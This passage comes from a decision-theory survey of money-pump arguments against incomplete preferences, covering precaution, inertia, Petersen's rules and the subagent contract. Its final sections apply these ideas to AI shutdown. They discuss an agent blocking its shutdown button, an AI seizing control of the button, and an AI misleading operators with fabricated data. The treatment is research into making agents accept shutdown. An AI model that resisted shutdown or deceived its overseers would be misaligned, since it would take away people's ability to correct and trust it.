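At every offer, accepting scores higher than refusing at one weight and lower at the other, so the agent may do either. The pump is now non-forcing, like the souring tree.

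An agent that actually tosses a coin each time will still do badly. It accepts A− with probability 1/2 and A−− with probability 1/4, so three times in four it pays for an apple it already had. It would do better if it knew it would refuse all later offers. Refusing A− would then be worth as much as A, and because A scores higher than A− at every weight, the lottery rule would require the agent to refuse A−.

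A smaller change removes the loss entirely. Suppose the agent uses the lottery rule only at the third offer and follows precaution at the first two. Since it may now refuse B, its permissible outcomes from the third offer onwards are B, A and B−. It prefers A to both A− and A−−, and it finds none of B, A and B− worse than either. Precaution then requires the agent to refuse the first two offers. It can still end up with B−, but it never ends up paying to keep its apple.

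Gustafsson's four premises entail Minimal Unidimensional Precaution whatever credences the agent has, so these calculations don't refute him. An agent that uses the lottery rule must therefore reject at least one premise. The single-souring premise is the natural one to give up. An agent that takes a reasonable risk and gets a worse outcome hasn't obviously been irrational, even if the risk concerned its own later choice.

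Denying separability also removes the loss. Suppose it is irrational for the agent to take anything worse than an option it has turned down. After refusing A−, it must refuse A−−, and after refusing B, it must refuse B−. Continuing past the first offer can then lead only to A or B. The agent prefers A to A− and does not prefer A− to B, so precaution requires it to refuse A−.

Self-regulation agrees with precaution in the souring and sweetening trees but not here. If the agent could choose directly among the outcomes of all the plans open to it at the second offer, it would reject A−−, because one of those plans leads to A. Self-regulation therefore forbids accepting A−− and, at the third offer, forbids the step that could lead to B−. The agent refuses A− and ends up with B. Gustafsson holds that his earlier objection to self-regulation also applies in this tree. A−− is worse than A, but an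 agent that would take B at the third offer would not carry out the plan that leads to A.

The agent's payment therefore depends on precaution at the third offer, and on the premises behind it, as well as on the gap between A and B. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, rely on substantive assumptions, and that one crucial assumption of the money pump for Completeness is likely to be false. It also separates two conclusions that people draw from such arguments. One is that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, and the other, common in work on AI safety, is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.

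A more recent money pump shows what the argument would look like without precaution. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) consider agents who have complete preferences and care about how clear their evidence is, for example by preferring bets with known chances. They show that, under some background assumptions, such an agent will sometimes prefer X to Y while knowing that learning whether some proposition is true would reverse this preference, whatever the answer. The agent starts with X−. It can pay for X−−, or it can learn whether the proposition is true and then choose between X− and Y. It predicts that it would then choose Y, which it now likes less than X−−, so it pays.

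In that tree, the agent's preferences settle every later choice, so ordinary backward induction is enough. When preference gaps leave later choices open, Gustafsson has to add a rule for those choices. Elga and Gustafsson cite Gustafsson's 2022 book and his forthcoming paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, for the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent vulnerable to money pumps.

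## Gains given up to stay safe

An agent with preference gaps can protect itself from money pumps by refusing to trade across a gap. But it will then miss any improvements it could reach only through such a trade. This suggests that agents with gaps can avoid exploitation only by refusing profitable opportunities.

### Keeping what one has

The inertia rule tells an agent to keep the status quo unless it prefers the alternative. The economist Truman Bewley proposed it in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986 and was published in 2002. The paper drops Completeness and represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The person prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. Bewley notes that without inertia, choices between gambles the person can't rank would be arbitrary. An investor who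 follows the rule will probably decline a new venture that is hard to evaluate, because accepting it requires a positive expected value under every function.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, the inertia rule never leaves it worse off than it started. The agent trades only for something it prefers to what it currently holds, so by transitivity it ends up either with what it started with or with something it prefers to that.

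In the two-criteria example, the agent accepts only trades that raise its score at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. It therefore can't go from A to B and then to A−, as a myopic chooser using maximality can.

The protection also covers offers the agent has refused. Suppose the agent turned down R while holding H, and later ended up with F, which it likes less than R. F is either H or something the agent prefers to H, so the agent must prefer R to H and would have accepted R when it was offered. An agent that follows the inertia rule therefore never ends up with anything worse than an item it has held or turned down.

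The inertia rule requires no foresight, but it protects an agent only if the agent's preferences contain no cycles. An agent with cyclic preferences can follow the rule and still accept every trade in the standard money pump, because it prefers each item it receives to the one it gives up. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) study a related standard called non-deteriorating choice, under which an agent never chooses anything worse than a reference option, and examine its implications when preferences are not fully transitive.

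An observer who inferred preferences from the choices of an agent with incomplete preferences might still find a cycle. Under the inertia rule, the agent keeps A− when offered B, keeps B when offered A, and trades A− for A. None of these choices harms it. Mandler (2025) argues more generally in *The Rationality of Choice* that preferences can be incomplete if they are judgements of welfare and intransitive if they are choices, and that in both cases agents can protect themselves by keeping the status quo.

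People tend to keep what they have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that preferences change with possessions. But that assumption makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves someone better or worse off, as Mandler (2004) objects in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*. Incomplete preferences can also explain the tendency, and they can stay fixed while possessions change. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses them to explain status quo bias and the postponing of choices. *Choices without preferences* (2025) treats conservative policies as an effective way to act on incomplete preferences.

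### The cost in the sweetening tree

In the sweetening tree, an agent holding A can trade it for B and then trade B for A+. An agent that follows the inertia rule knows that it would keep B once it had it, because it does not prefer A+ to B. The first trade would therefore leave it with B, which it does not prefer to A, so it keeps A, although two trades would have brought it A+.

The agent correctly predicts its later choice. The inertia rule makes that choice predictable, because it determines what the agent will do where its preferences leave the choice open. But the choice it determines prevents the agent from getting A+.

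A precautionary chooser treats the second choice as open and must accept the first trade. It ends up with B or A+, never with A.

An agent that misses A+ = (11, 0) gives up only one point on the first criterion, but the loss can be larger. Suppose the second offer is (a, 0) instead of A+. An agent holding B = (0, 10) would accept it only if a were above 15, because with a weight of 0.4 on the first criterion, B and (15, 0) both score 6. If a is 15 or less, the agent foresees that it would keep B, so it stays with (10, 0). If a is above 15, it foresees that it would accept the second offer, so it accepts the first one too. A myopic agent that follows the inertia rule compares only A and B at the first offer, so it refuses B however large a is.

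Over a longer series of offers, even an agent with foresight can miss an arbitrarily large gain. Suppose each offer, if accepted, replaces what the agent holds, and the series ends when the agent refuses one.

| Offer | Agent holds | Agent could get | Scores at w = 0.4 | Scores at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 4.0 and 6.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 |
| Second | (0, 10) | (14, 0) | 6.0 and 5.6 | 4.0 and 8.4 |
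| Third | (14, 0) | (0, 20) | 5.6 and 12.0 | 8.4 and 8.0 |
| Fourth | (0, 20) | (28, 0) | 12.0 and 11.2 | 8.0 and 16.8 |

At every offer, the agent has a preferential gap between what it holds and what it is offered. An agent that follows the inertia rule would refuse the fourth offer, so accepting the third would leave it with (0, 20). It does not prefer this to (14, 0), so it would refuse the third offer too, and by the same reasoning the second and the first. It keeps (10, 0) although it could have had (28, 0). More offers of the same kind could double the final amount repeatedly, and the agent would still refuse the first.

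The precautionary chooser must accept the first three offers and may accept or refuse the fourth. It ends up with (0, 20) or (28, 0), each of which it prefers to (10, 0).

### What counts as the status quo

The agent misses A+ because B becomes its new status quo after the first trade. If it instead compared every outcome with its starting point, A, it would look for a plan that ends in something it prefers to A. In the sweetening tree, the only such plan leads to A+.

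This version of the rule avoids both losses and missed gains in any known tree without chance, provided that the agent can keep its starting point and has transitive preferences. The agent considers all the available outcomes it prefers to its starting point and picks one to which it prefers no other in that group. If the group is empty, it stays where it is. If the agent preferred some other available outcome to the one it picked, then by transitivity it would also prefer that outcome to its starting point. That outcome would then be in the group, so the agent would not have made the pick it did.

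However, the agent has to carry out its plan. Once it holds B, it can no longer get A, and it has no preference between B and A+. It can insist on A+ only by considering an option it has lost, which decision-tree separability rules out.

Bewley recognizes that it is hard to say what the status quo is for someone who plans a whole life in advance. He also asks why such a person should choose only plans they prefer to the status quo, since choosing a plan that their preferences don't rank against it would be equally rational. He answers that this inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it.

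Bewley's theory protects against money pumps differently depending on whether the agent foresees the offers. When an offer comes as a surprise, the agent keeps its existing plan, which is the status quo, unless it prefers another. When the agent foresees the offers, it avoids the pump by choosing an undominated plan at the start and following it. In the sweetening tree, such a plan leads to A+ or B, so Bewley's theory doesn't imply that an agent who knows the tree must settle for A.

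In another version of Bewley's theory, the agent foresees new options but uses one only if it prefers its plan with that option to the same plan without it. Bewley proves that an undominated plan of this kind exists if the options that arrive at different times are independent in a suitable sense, but it may not exist otherwise.

In the sweetening tree, trading A for B changes the score by 10 − 20w, and trading B for A+ changes it by 21w − 10. The first trade lowers the score when w is above 0.5, and the second lowers it when w is below about 0.476, but together they always raise it by w. An agent that accepts a trade only if that trade alone raises the score at every weight will miss this gain, just as an agent with imprecise credences can refuse two bets that are favourable together.

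Bewley also shows that a person can end up worse off by ignoring an offer that may come later. A borrower will earn 3 or 5 units and thinks the probability of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. If no insurance will be available, borrowing 2 units is an undominated plan. Someone then offers insurance that pays 2 units if income is low and costs 1 unit if it is high. Buying a little would help if the probability of low income were 1/3 and hurt if it were 1/6, so under the inertia rule the borrower declines.

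A borrower who had considered this possibility could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if someone offered it. That plan is better at every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer. Bewley concludes that ignoring the possibility is not rational. He defends a looser form of inertia for people who cannot plan for everything, partly because it saves them from constantly changing their plans.

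### Declining, missing and losing

The objection that an agent gives up profitable opportunities to stay safe can conflate declining an option that is not better, missing a sure gain, and accepting a sure loss.

An agent that refuses B in the souring tree and keeps A gives up no gain, because it prefers none of the available outcomes (A, B and A−) to A. B scores 2 points more than A at a weight of 0.4 but 2 points less at a weight of 0.6. Calling the refusal a missed gain would mean using the first weight and ignoring the second, but the agent's preferences depend on both.

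Bewley describes a similar case in a market. Two traders with very unequal endowments might not insure each other, because neither will leave the status quo for a gamble they cannot rank above it. The result can still be Pareto optimal, meaning that no trade would give both of them something they prefer, even though an economist might expect them to trade.

In the sweetening tree, an agent that keeps A misses a sure gain, because it could have had A+, which it prefers. But it is no worse off than when it started, so it has not suffered a sure loss.

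In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent pays ten cents to keep an apple that it could have kept for free. The payment is both a loss and a missed gain, because it leaves the agent ten cents worse off than when it started and ten cents short of the best it could have done with the apple. Any agent that could have kept what it started with but ends up with something worse has missed a gain in this sense, but an agent can also miss a gain without losing anything.

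The agent pays in this pump because it tries to avoid missing a gain later. The only reason it would have to take B at the third offer is to avoid ending up with B−, which is worse than B but not worse than A.

An agent that follows the inertia rule refuses all four offers and keeps A, and it misses no gain because the pump contains nothing it prefers to A. So inertia does better than precaution in this pump, though it does worse in the sweetening tree. Gustafsson would still object to refusing B, because his premises imply that refusing B is irrational even for an agent that is certain it would later refuse B−.

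### Unexploitable and opportunistic agents

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defines two standards for agents. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences can never compel it to take a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never takes a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit either. Opportunism is the stronger standard, since an agent that never takes a sure loss can't be compelled to take one.

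Thornley proposed using preference gaps to design AI agents that let people shut them down, while Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such gaps lead agents to dominated outcomes. In response, Petersen argues that preference gaps need not lead to dominated outcomes.

The results require only Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity. It rules out any cycle in which the agent weakly prefers each option to the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when some complete and transitive ranking extends them.

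They also use strong maximality, a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than some other available option. It then eliminates any option that it finds exactly as good as one already eliminated. When preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing, so strong maximality is the same as maximality.

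Petersen proves that a myopic agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable under certainty if it uses strong maximality. Each step of a forcing pump would have to give the agent something it prefers to what it holds. If those steps left it with something worse than it started with, its preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. If there is a preferential gap between the options at some step, the agent may refuse the trade, so the pump is no longer forcing.

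This is consistent with the Precaution Money Pump, which exploits agents that look ahead and follow precaution. A myopic agent would refuse to trade A for A− at the first offer, but it is not opportunistic, because it may still go from A to B to A− in the souring tree.

Petersen adds a condition to strong maximality to make a naive chooser opportunistic. The resulting rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan only if it is acceptable among the plans now available and no other such plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point. In the souring tree, A− and B are both acceptable at the second choice when compared only with each other. But B was acceptable at the start and A− was not, so the agent must take B. Taking B doesn't go against the agent's preferences, because it has no preference between A− and B.

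Petersen proves that under certainty, a naive chooser with this rule can reach every outcome that strong maximality accepts in the whole tree, and no others. In the souring tree it ends up with A or B, so it does not have to refuse B to avoid A−. In the sweetening tree it ends up with A+ or B.

The agent's plans also remain consistent under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen also assumes that the agent's preferences are stable and that it evaluates a plan by what it would do in each contingency. The restriction on probabilities comes from naive choice and applies equally to agents with complete preferences.

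When a sophisticated chooser reaches a tie or a preferential gap during backward induction, Petersen uses a splitting procedure from Rabinowicz. The agent solves the tree once for each option it might take at that point, then picks its favourite solution. With strong maximality alone, the procedure does not guarantee opportunism, because backward induction compares options only locally.

An agent that plans by working backwards can end up with a worse option than it could have had if its preferences are not transitive. Suppose it prefers C to D and D to E but has a gap between C and E. It can take E, or go on to a choice between C and D. Working backwards, it eliminates D because it prefers C. It then compares E only with C, finds a gap, and may take E, even though it prefers D to E and could have had D.

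Petersen proves that backward induction with Dynamic Strong Maximality avoids this problem under certainty. With this method, the agent always reaches an outcome that strong maximality accepts in the whole tree. Under uncertainty, its plans remain consistent even if the probability of an event depends on what it plans to do afterwards. In a 2024 talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, Petersen also says that standard maximality with backward induction is not enough for dynamic consistency, but that another rule is, without requiring transitivity.

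| Chooser | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong maximality | Unexploitable under certainty, but not opportunistic |
| Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Opportunistic under certainty; consistent under uncertainty if probabilities do not depend on later plans |
| Sophisticated | Strong maximality with splitting | Opportunism not guaranteed |
| Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality with splitting | Opportunistic under certainty; consistent under uncertainty even if probabilities depend on later plans |

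### What the agent gives up instead

The next table compares the policies for an agent with transitive preferences that knows the whole tree and carries out its plan.

| Policy | Souring tree | Sweetening tree | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia, with a new status quo after each trade | A | A | A |
| Inertia, measured from the starting point | A | A+ | A |
| Precaution | A | A+ or B | A− |
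| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A+ or B | A or B |

The first policy misses A+ in the sweetening tree, and the precaution policy ends up with A− in the pump. The other two policies avoid every dominated outcome in the table, so an agent with preference gaps can avoid both exploitation and missed gains.

These two policies instead have the drawback that the agent must let the past influence its choices. At the second choice in the souring tree, Dynamic Strong Maximality forbids A− only because of how it compared with other options when A was still available. Separability rules this out, so Petersen's results don't refute the argument for the Precaution Money Pump. Even so, the agent never has to take an option it disprefers.

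The guarantees also depend on the agent's knowledge of the tree. In the sweetening tree, an agent that thinks going on can lead only to B may keep A and then learn that it could have had A+. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can make the same mistake if it is indifferent between A and B, since it too would have no reason to go on.

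## Filling in preferences as choices are made

An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and gives up A in the souring tree must then choose B over A−. It therefore acts as if it preferred B, although it has a preference gap between the two. If every choice settles some later ones in this way, an agent that avoids dominated outcomes might come to behave as if it had no preference gaps.

Whether this happens depends on what "complete" means. There are at least three readings:

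- An agent's attitudes are complete if it has no preference gaps.
- Its behaviour is complete within one tree if some complete and transitive ranking puts the outcome it reaches at least as high as every other outcome it could have reached.
- Its behaviour is complete across all trees if a single ranking of this kind fits everything it might do in every tree it might face.

The ranking must also be consistent with any preferences we already know the agent has, such as A+ over A. Without that restriction, some ranking would fit almost anything the agent did.

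In a tree without chance, an agent with transitive preferences that reaches an undominated outcome always behaves, within that tree, as if its preferences were complete. It prefers no other available outcome to the one it reaches, so we can extend its preferences to a complete ranking with that outcome at the top. But this shows very little, because the same agent might keep A on one occasion and go on to take B on another, and a different ranking would fit each choice.

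Taking B over A− after giving up A also doesn't show that the agent's attitudes have changed. An agent that prefers B to A− would normally accept some loss to raise its chance of getting B instead of A−, but an agent that takes B only because it has given up A might not. Thornley leaves open whether an artificial agent that takes B after giving up A would also accept such a loss.

The third reading matters most for predicting what an agent will do in new situations. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, some writers on AI safety argue that agents behaving as if they maximize expected utility will probably seek power and resist being shut down. Their argument relies on predictions of this kind.

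### A committee that gains from a contract

John Wentworth once argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can be modelled as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and the power to veto any trade. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the committee would do better if its members gave up some of their vetoes in advance, and that doing so would fill the gaps in its preferences.

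In their example, the committee consists of the two authors, who have to share a pizza. They assign these utilities to the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. The committee has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, because John ranks anchovy last of the three and David ranks it first. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are therefore related in the same way as A, A+ and B.

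Suppose someone offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, and later anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. A committee that starts with mushroom keeps it, although both members would rather have pepperoni.

In the simplest contract, John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second. The committee then acts on a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But David might not sign if they are likely to have anchovy without the contract, because signing would then mostly replace anchovy, his favourite of the three middle toppings, with pepperoni.

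Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. Each member gives up his veto with some probability, and the members choose the probabilities so that the overall chance of anchovy stays the same. Suppose the pizzeria gives them mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4, then offers both swaps in order.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
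|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

David loses under the second contract, but both members gain under the third, which leaves the chance of anchovy at 3/4 and shifts the whole chance of mushroom to pepperoni. Both prefer that change, whatever they think of anchovy.

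Wentworth and Lorell generalize from this example. Whenever an agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them, it can gain by adding a preference for B over A with some probability and one for A+ over B with some probability. If no three options are related in this way, the agent's gaps behave like indifference, and a utility function can represent its preferences. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize utility. An agent without literal subagents could get the same gain by committing in advance or changing its own preferences.

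Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and point out several gaps in it. The argument requires the members to agree on how likely each offer is, and to look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A member who looked ahead while trading might accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could still arise if a designer, evolution or a training process with foresight shaped the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

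### Thornley's rule

A committee that refuses every trade any member would veto follows the inertia rule. Thornley objected that agents with incomplete preferences can choose in other ways.

He proposed what he calls the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's for agents with several probability functions. It forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that every utility function ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The rule implies two policies:

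- If the agent has turned down an option, it will not settle for anything it disprefers to that option.
- If the agent will be able to get an option later, it will not settle for anything it disprefers to that option now.

The first policy, from *There are no coherence theorems*, rules out A− in the souring tree, and the second rules out stopping at A in the sweetening tree. A committee that starts with mushroom and knows that both swaps are coming will therefore make the first one and end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which leaves no chance of mushroom for a contract to convert.

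An agent that doesn't know pepperoni is coming may keep mushroom, but it won't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won. He accepts that a designer with foresight might want to fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but he denies that this shows agents would fill them themselves.

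Even the designer's gain depends on which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. With probability 1/2, choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, and with probability 1/2, choosing A would have led to an offer of B+. The agent's chance of missing an improvement is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, making it always choose B lowers the chance to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can follow Thornley's rule.

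### When later offers are uncertain

Wentworth answered that foresight isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which trades will be available. In the pizza example, he and Lorell don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni for anchovy. He thinks small decision trees make Thornley's rule look better than it would in a realistic environment.

Thornley responds by treating an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose that if the agent trades A for B, it has an even chance of being offered A+ for B, which it would accept. In the two-criteria example, trading is worth (5.5, 5). With a weight of 0.4 on the first criterion, trading scores 5.2 and keeping A scores 4. With a weight of 0.6, trading scores 5.3 and keeping A scores 6. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between trading and keeping A, so neither plan is dominated.

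This answers the objection for each plan on its own, but an agent that picks its plan at random can still do worse than it needs to. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to keep A or to trade it for B and make no further trades. Before the toss, it has equal chances of A and B, worth (5, 5). If it instead planned to trade and take A+ whenever possible, it would have equal chances of A+ and B, worth (5.5, 5), which it prefers.

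So Wentworth and Lorell are right that some commitments would benefit an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences by chance. But the agent only has to rule out that coin toss. It may still keep A for certain or trade for B and keep it, so it can benefit without having complete preferences.

### Two menus that no single ranking fits

One commenter suggested that an agent following Thornley's rule would be indistinguishable from an agent with complete preferences. Thornley replied with an example in which the agent trades A for B, then B for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. If it were indifferent between A and B, as its first two trades suggest, it would prefer B+ to A and accept the third trade.

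The commenter pointed out that an agent that ranks A highest could do the same if it knew it would end up with A, since nothing requires it to take the shortest route. A single sequence of choices therefore isn't enough evidence, and we have to compare what the agent would do in separate problems.

Petersen compares two separate problems for an agent with gaps between all A-type and B-type options. In the first, the agent chooses once from {A, A+, B} and may take A+ or B. In the second, it chooses once from {A+, B, B+} and may take A+ or B+.

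| Preferences | Permissible from {A, A+, B} | Permissible from {A+, B, B+} |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between A-type and B-type options | A+ or B | A+ or B+ |
| Complete, with A+ level with B | A+ or B | B+ |
| Complete, with A+ level with B+ | A+ | A+ or B+ |

A complete ranking allows both A+ and B from the first menu only if it ranks them equally. Since B+ is better than B, B+ is then also better than A+, and the agent must choose B+ from the second menu. To allow both A+ and B+ from the second menu, the ranking must rank those two equally, which makes A+ better than B. Every other complete ranking allows only one option from each menu.

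An observer might not notice the difference. If the agent settles each choice with a fair coin, there are four equally likely pairs of choices, and three of them fit some complete ranking. The exception is taking B from the first menu and A+ from the second. A complete ranking would then have to put B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+, which is impossible because B+ is better than B.

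A similar problem can arise within one tree if the agent keeps more than one item. In another of Petersen's examples, the agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both items it chose. Assume that improving either item improves the pair. The agent may end up with A and A+, with B+ and A+, or with B+ and B, but not with A and B, because it could have had A+ and B+. A complete ranking that compares each pair of items in the same way can't permit all three outcomes. Permitting A and A+ requires A to be at least as good as B+, while permitting B+ and B requires B to be at least as good as A+.

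One reply was that if some complete ranking fits whatever the agent ends up doing, a designer could build an agent with that ranking instead. That may be true for a single known problem, but the designer would need different rankings for different problems to match everything the agent with incomplete preferences might do.

### How far the rule fills gaps

Another objection to Thornley's rule is that it gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Each option the agent turns down further constrains its later choices, much as acting narrows an agent's credences under a proposal that Adam Elga discusses. One commenter called the rule a lazy way of completing preferences, because it adds each preference only when a choice requires it.

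Thornley partly agrees. He says an agent's preferences become effectively complete once it has turned down, for every pair of options with a preferential gap between them, something it prefers to one of the two. Depending on the choices the agent faces, this could take a very long time or never happen.

The table of options in the two-criteria example has four A-type and two B-type options, with eight gaps between them. Suppose the agent turns down A. It may no longer choose A− or A−−, which settles the four gaps involving those options. The other four gaps, between A+ or A and B or B−, remain open. The gap between A+ and B stays open until the agent turns down something better than one of them.

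How much this matters also depends on how long the agent remembers the options it has rejected. If it forgets them at the end of each decision tree, it starts every new problem with all the gaps in its preferences unfilled, whereas if it never forgets them, the constraints on its later choices accumulate.

An agent might also fill gaps in its preferences deliberately. Thornley concedes that it may have no reason to refuse a chance to do this if it gives up nothing in exchange. If it came to prefer A to B, it would choose A over B, and it has no preference against that choice now. He mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that the new preference could lead to other choices that look bad from the agent's present point of view, but the short version he had seen didn't convince him. So even if an agent doesn't need to fill its gaps to avoid dominated outcomes, it may not need to keep them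 for that purpose either.

### Petersen's bound

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls the worry about gradual completion "trammelling", his term for cases where repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. His results concern Dynamic Strong Maximality, which resembles Thornley's rule.

He and Eric Chen argue that no trammelling occurs for an agent that knows its decision tree, because the agent chooses among whole plans at the start. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but it could have chosen either. In the souring tree, the plan for A− was never permissible, so an agent that later refuses A− has lost no option it had at the start. The same argument covers trees with chance events if the probability of an event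 doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

The argument doesn't work for an agent that discovers new choices as it goes. Suppose the agent thinks it is choosing once between A and B, takes B, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A−. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes it refuse the swap, because it could have had A. The agent never got to compare plans for A, B and A− together, so the rule has settled a choice that would otherwise have been open.

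Petersen proves limits on this effect for trees without chance:

- If the new choices lead only to outcomes that were already available, no trammelling occurs.
- If new outcomes appear and preferences are transitive, the choice stays open among available options that have gaps between them, provided the agent prefers no prospect at all to any of them.
- If comparability is transitive too, the agent's prospects fall into classes. It can compare any two prospects in the same class and no two from different classes. The choice always stays open among the best prospects from each class, so there are at least as many such prospects as there are classes.

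Comparability is transitive if X is comparable with Z whenever X is comparable with Y and Y is comparable with Z. In Petersen's example, each prospect has a type and a score, and the agent compares scores only within a type. It picks the best-scoring prospect of each type, and it never has to favour one type, however many later choices it makes.

The two-criteria example doesn't meet this condition if we include large differences. The agent can compare A = (10, 0) with (6, 0), and (6, 0) with B, but it has a gap between A and B. The bound by classes therefore applies when no improvement, however large, would make an option of one type better than an option of another. Many ordinary gaps, such as those between careers, probably don't meet this condition, since a large enough rise in salary could settle the choice.

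### Whether open plans are enough for shutdown

Thornley's proposal for AI uses gaps of the unlimited kind. He wants an agent to have a preference gap between any two courses of events in which it shuts down at different times. The agent would then have no reason to sacrifice anything to hasten or delay its shutdown, but could still work for better results given a particular shutdown time.

In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent's behavior matters for this purpose, not which plans it could have chosen. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, it has filled the gaps in its preferences immediately instead of gradually. An agent that picked a plan on which nobody presses the shutdown button might stop its operators from pressing it.

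Petersen replied that picking one permissible plan doesn't mean preferring it. An agent that takes B from {A, A+, B} might take A+ if it faced the same menu again. He cares about which plans are permissible because an agent with no preference between them has no reason to shift probability from one to another. But he agreed that this isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said the other conditions in Thornley's proposal have to keep the agent from interfering with the button.

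Another commenter applied the sweetening tree to the button. Suppose nobody presses the button in A or A+, but somebody does in B. An agent that foresees A+ will give up A, so it will act to reach a state where the button has been pressed, because it might gain from this later. Petersen answered that the agent may end up with either A+ or B and has no reason to favour one. That is right about the final outcomes, but the agent must still take the first step, and the worry about that step remains.

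In a later exchange, Thornley relied on a further principle. An agent should prefer one lottery to another if it has at least as high an expected utility given shutdown at each possible time, and a higher one given shutdown at some time. His example has two possible shutdown times:

| Option | Probability of early shutdown | Total utility if early | Probability of late shutdown | Total utility if late |
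|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

Blocking the button makes late shutdown much more likely, but it lowers the agent's utility by one unit no matter when shutdown happens. The agent therefore prefers to leave the button alone. Thornley argues that filling gaps in the agent's preferences won't change this, because it adds preferences where there were none without reversing existing ones.

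The principle protects the button only if resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off at some shutdown time and better off at none. Thornley calls this a hypothesis. A commenter suggested cases where it might fail, such as an AI that takes control of the button when it has nothing better to do, or one that misleads its operators because making up data takes less effort than collecting it. In such cases, the agent might have no prior preference against resisting, and how it fills its preference gaps could then affect whether it resists.

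## Choosing at random when neither option is preferred

An agent whose preferences remain incomplete still has to choose between options it doesn't rank, and it could do so by tossing a coin. Being unpredictable can make it harder for others to plan a series of trades that exploits the agent, but how much this protects it depends on how many offers it gets and what it remembers.

### Arbitrary choices and unpredictable ones

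An agent that prefers neither of two options can still be easy to predict. For example, it might always take the newest item on offer in such cases. Its preferences give no reason for this habit, but an exploiter who notices it can offer B for A, then A− for B, and collect a payment every time.

If the agent tosses a coin instead, neither it nor the exploiter can predict any single choice. But an exploiter that knows the odds can still calculate its average profit, which is enough if it deals with many such agents.

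An agent might also know what it will do when others don't. Suppose it has privately decided to trade A for B and then keep B. The exploiter might think the agent is as likely as not to take A−, but the agent knows it won't. The agent would be just as safe if it announced its decision, and the exploiter would then know not to expect a payment.

### What an exploiter can expect to earn

A simple calculation, which is not in Gustafsson's book, makes his point that non-forcing pumps are poor schemes for an exploiter more precise. The agent starts with A and the exploiter with B, and A− is A minus a fee f. If the agent accepts both trades, the exploiter gets B back and keeps the fee. If the agent accepts only the first, the exploiter has A instead of B. Let d be the exploiter's loss from that swap.

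A myopic chooser that tosses a fair coin for each trade ends up with A− with probability 1/4 and with B with probability 1/4. The exploiter's expected profit is therefore

f/4 − d/4 = (f − d)/4.

The scheme makes money on average only if the fee exceeds d. The exploiter loses an average of five cents per attempt if the fee is ten cents and it values an orange at 30 cents more than an apple.

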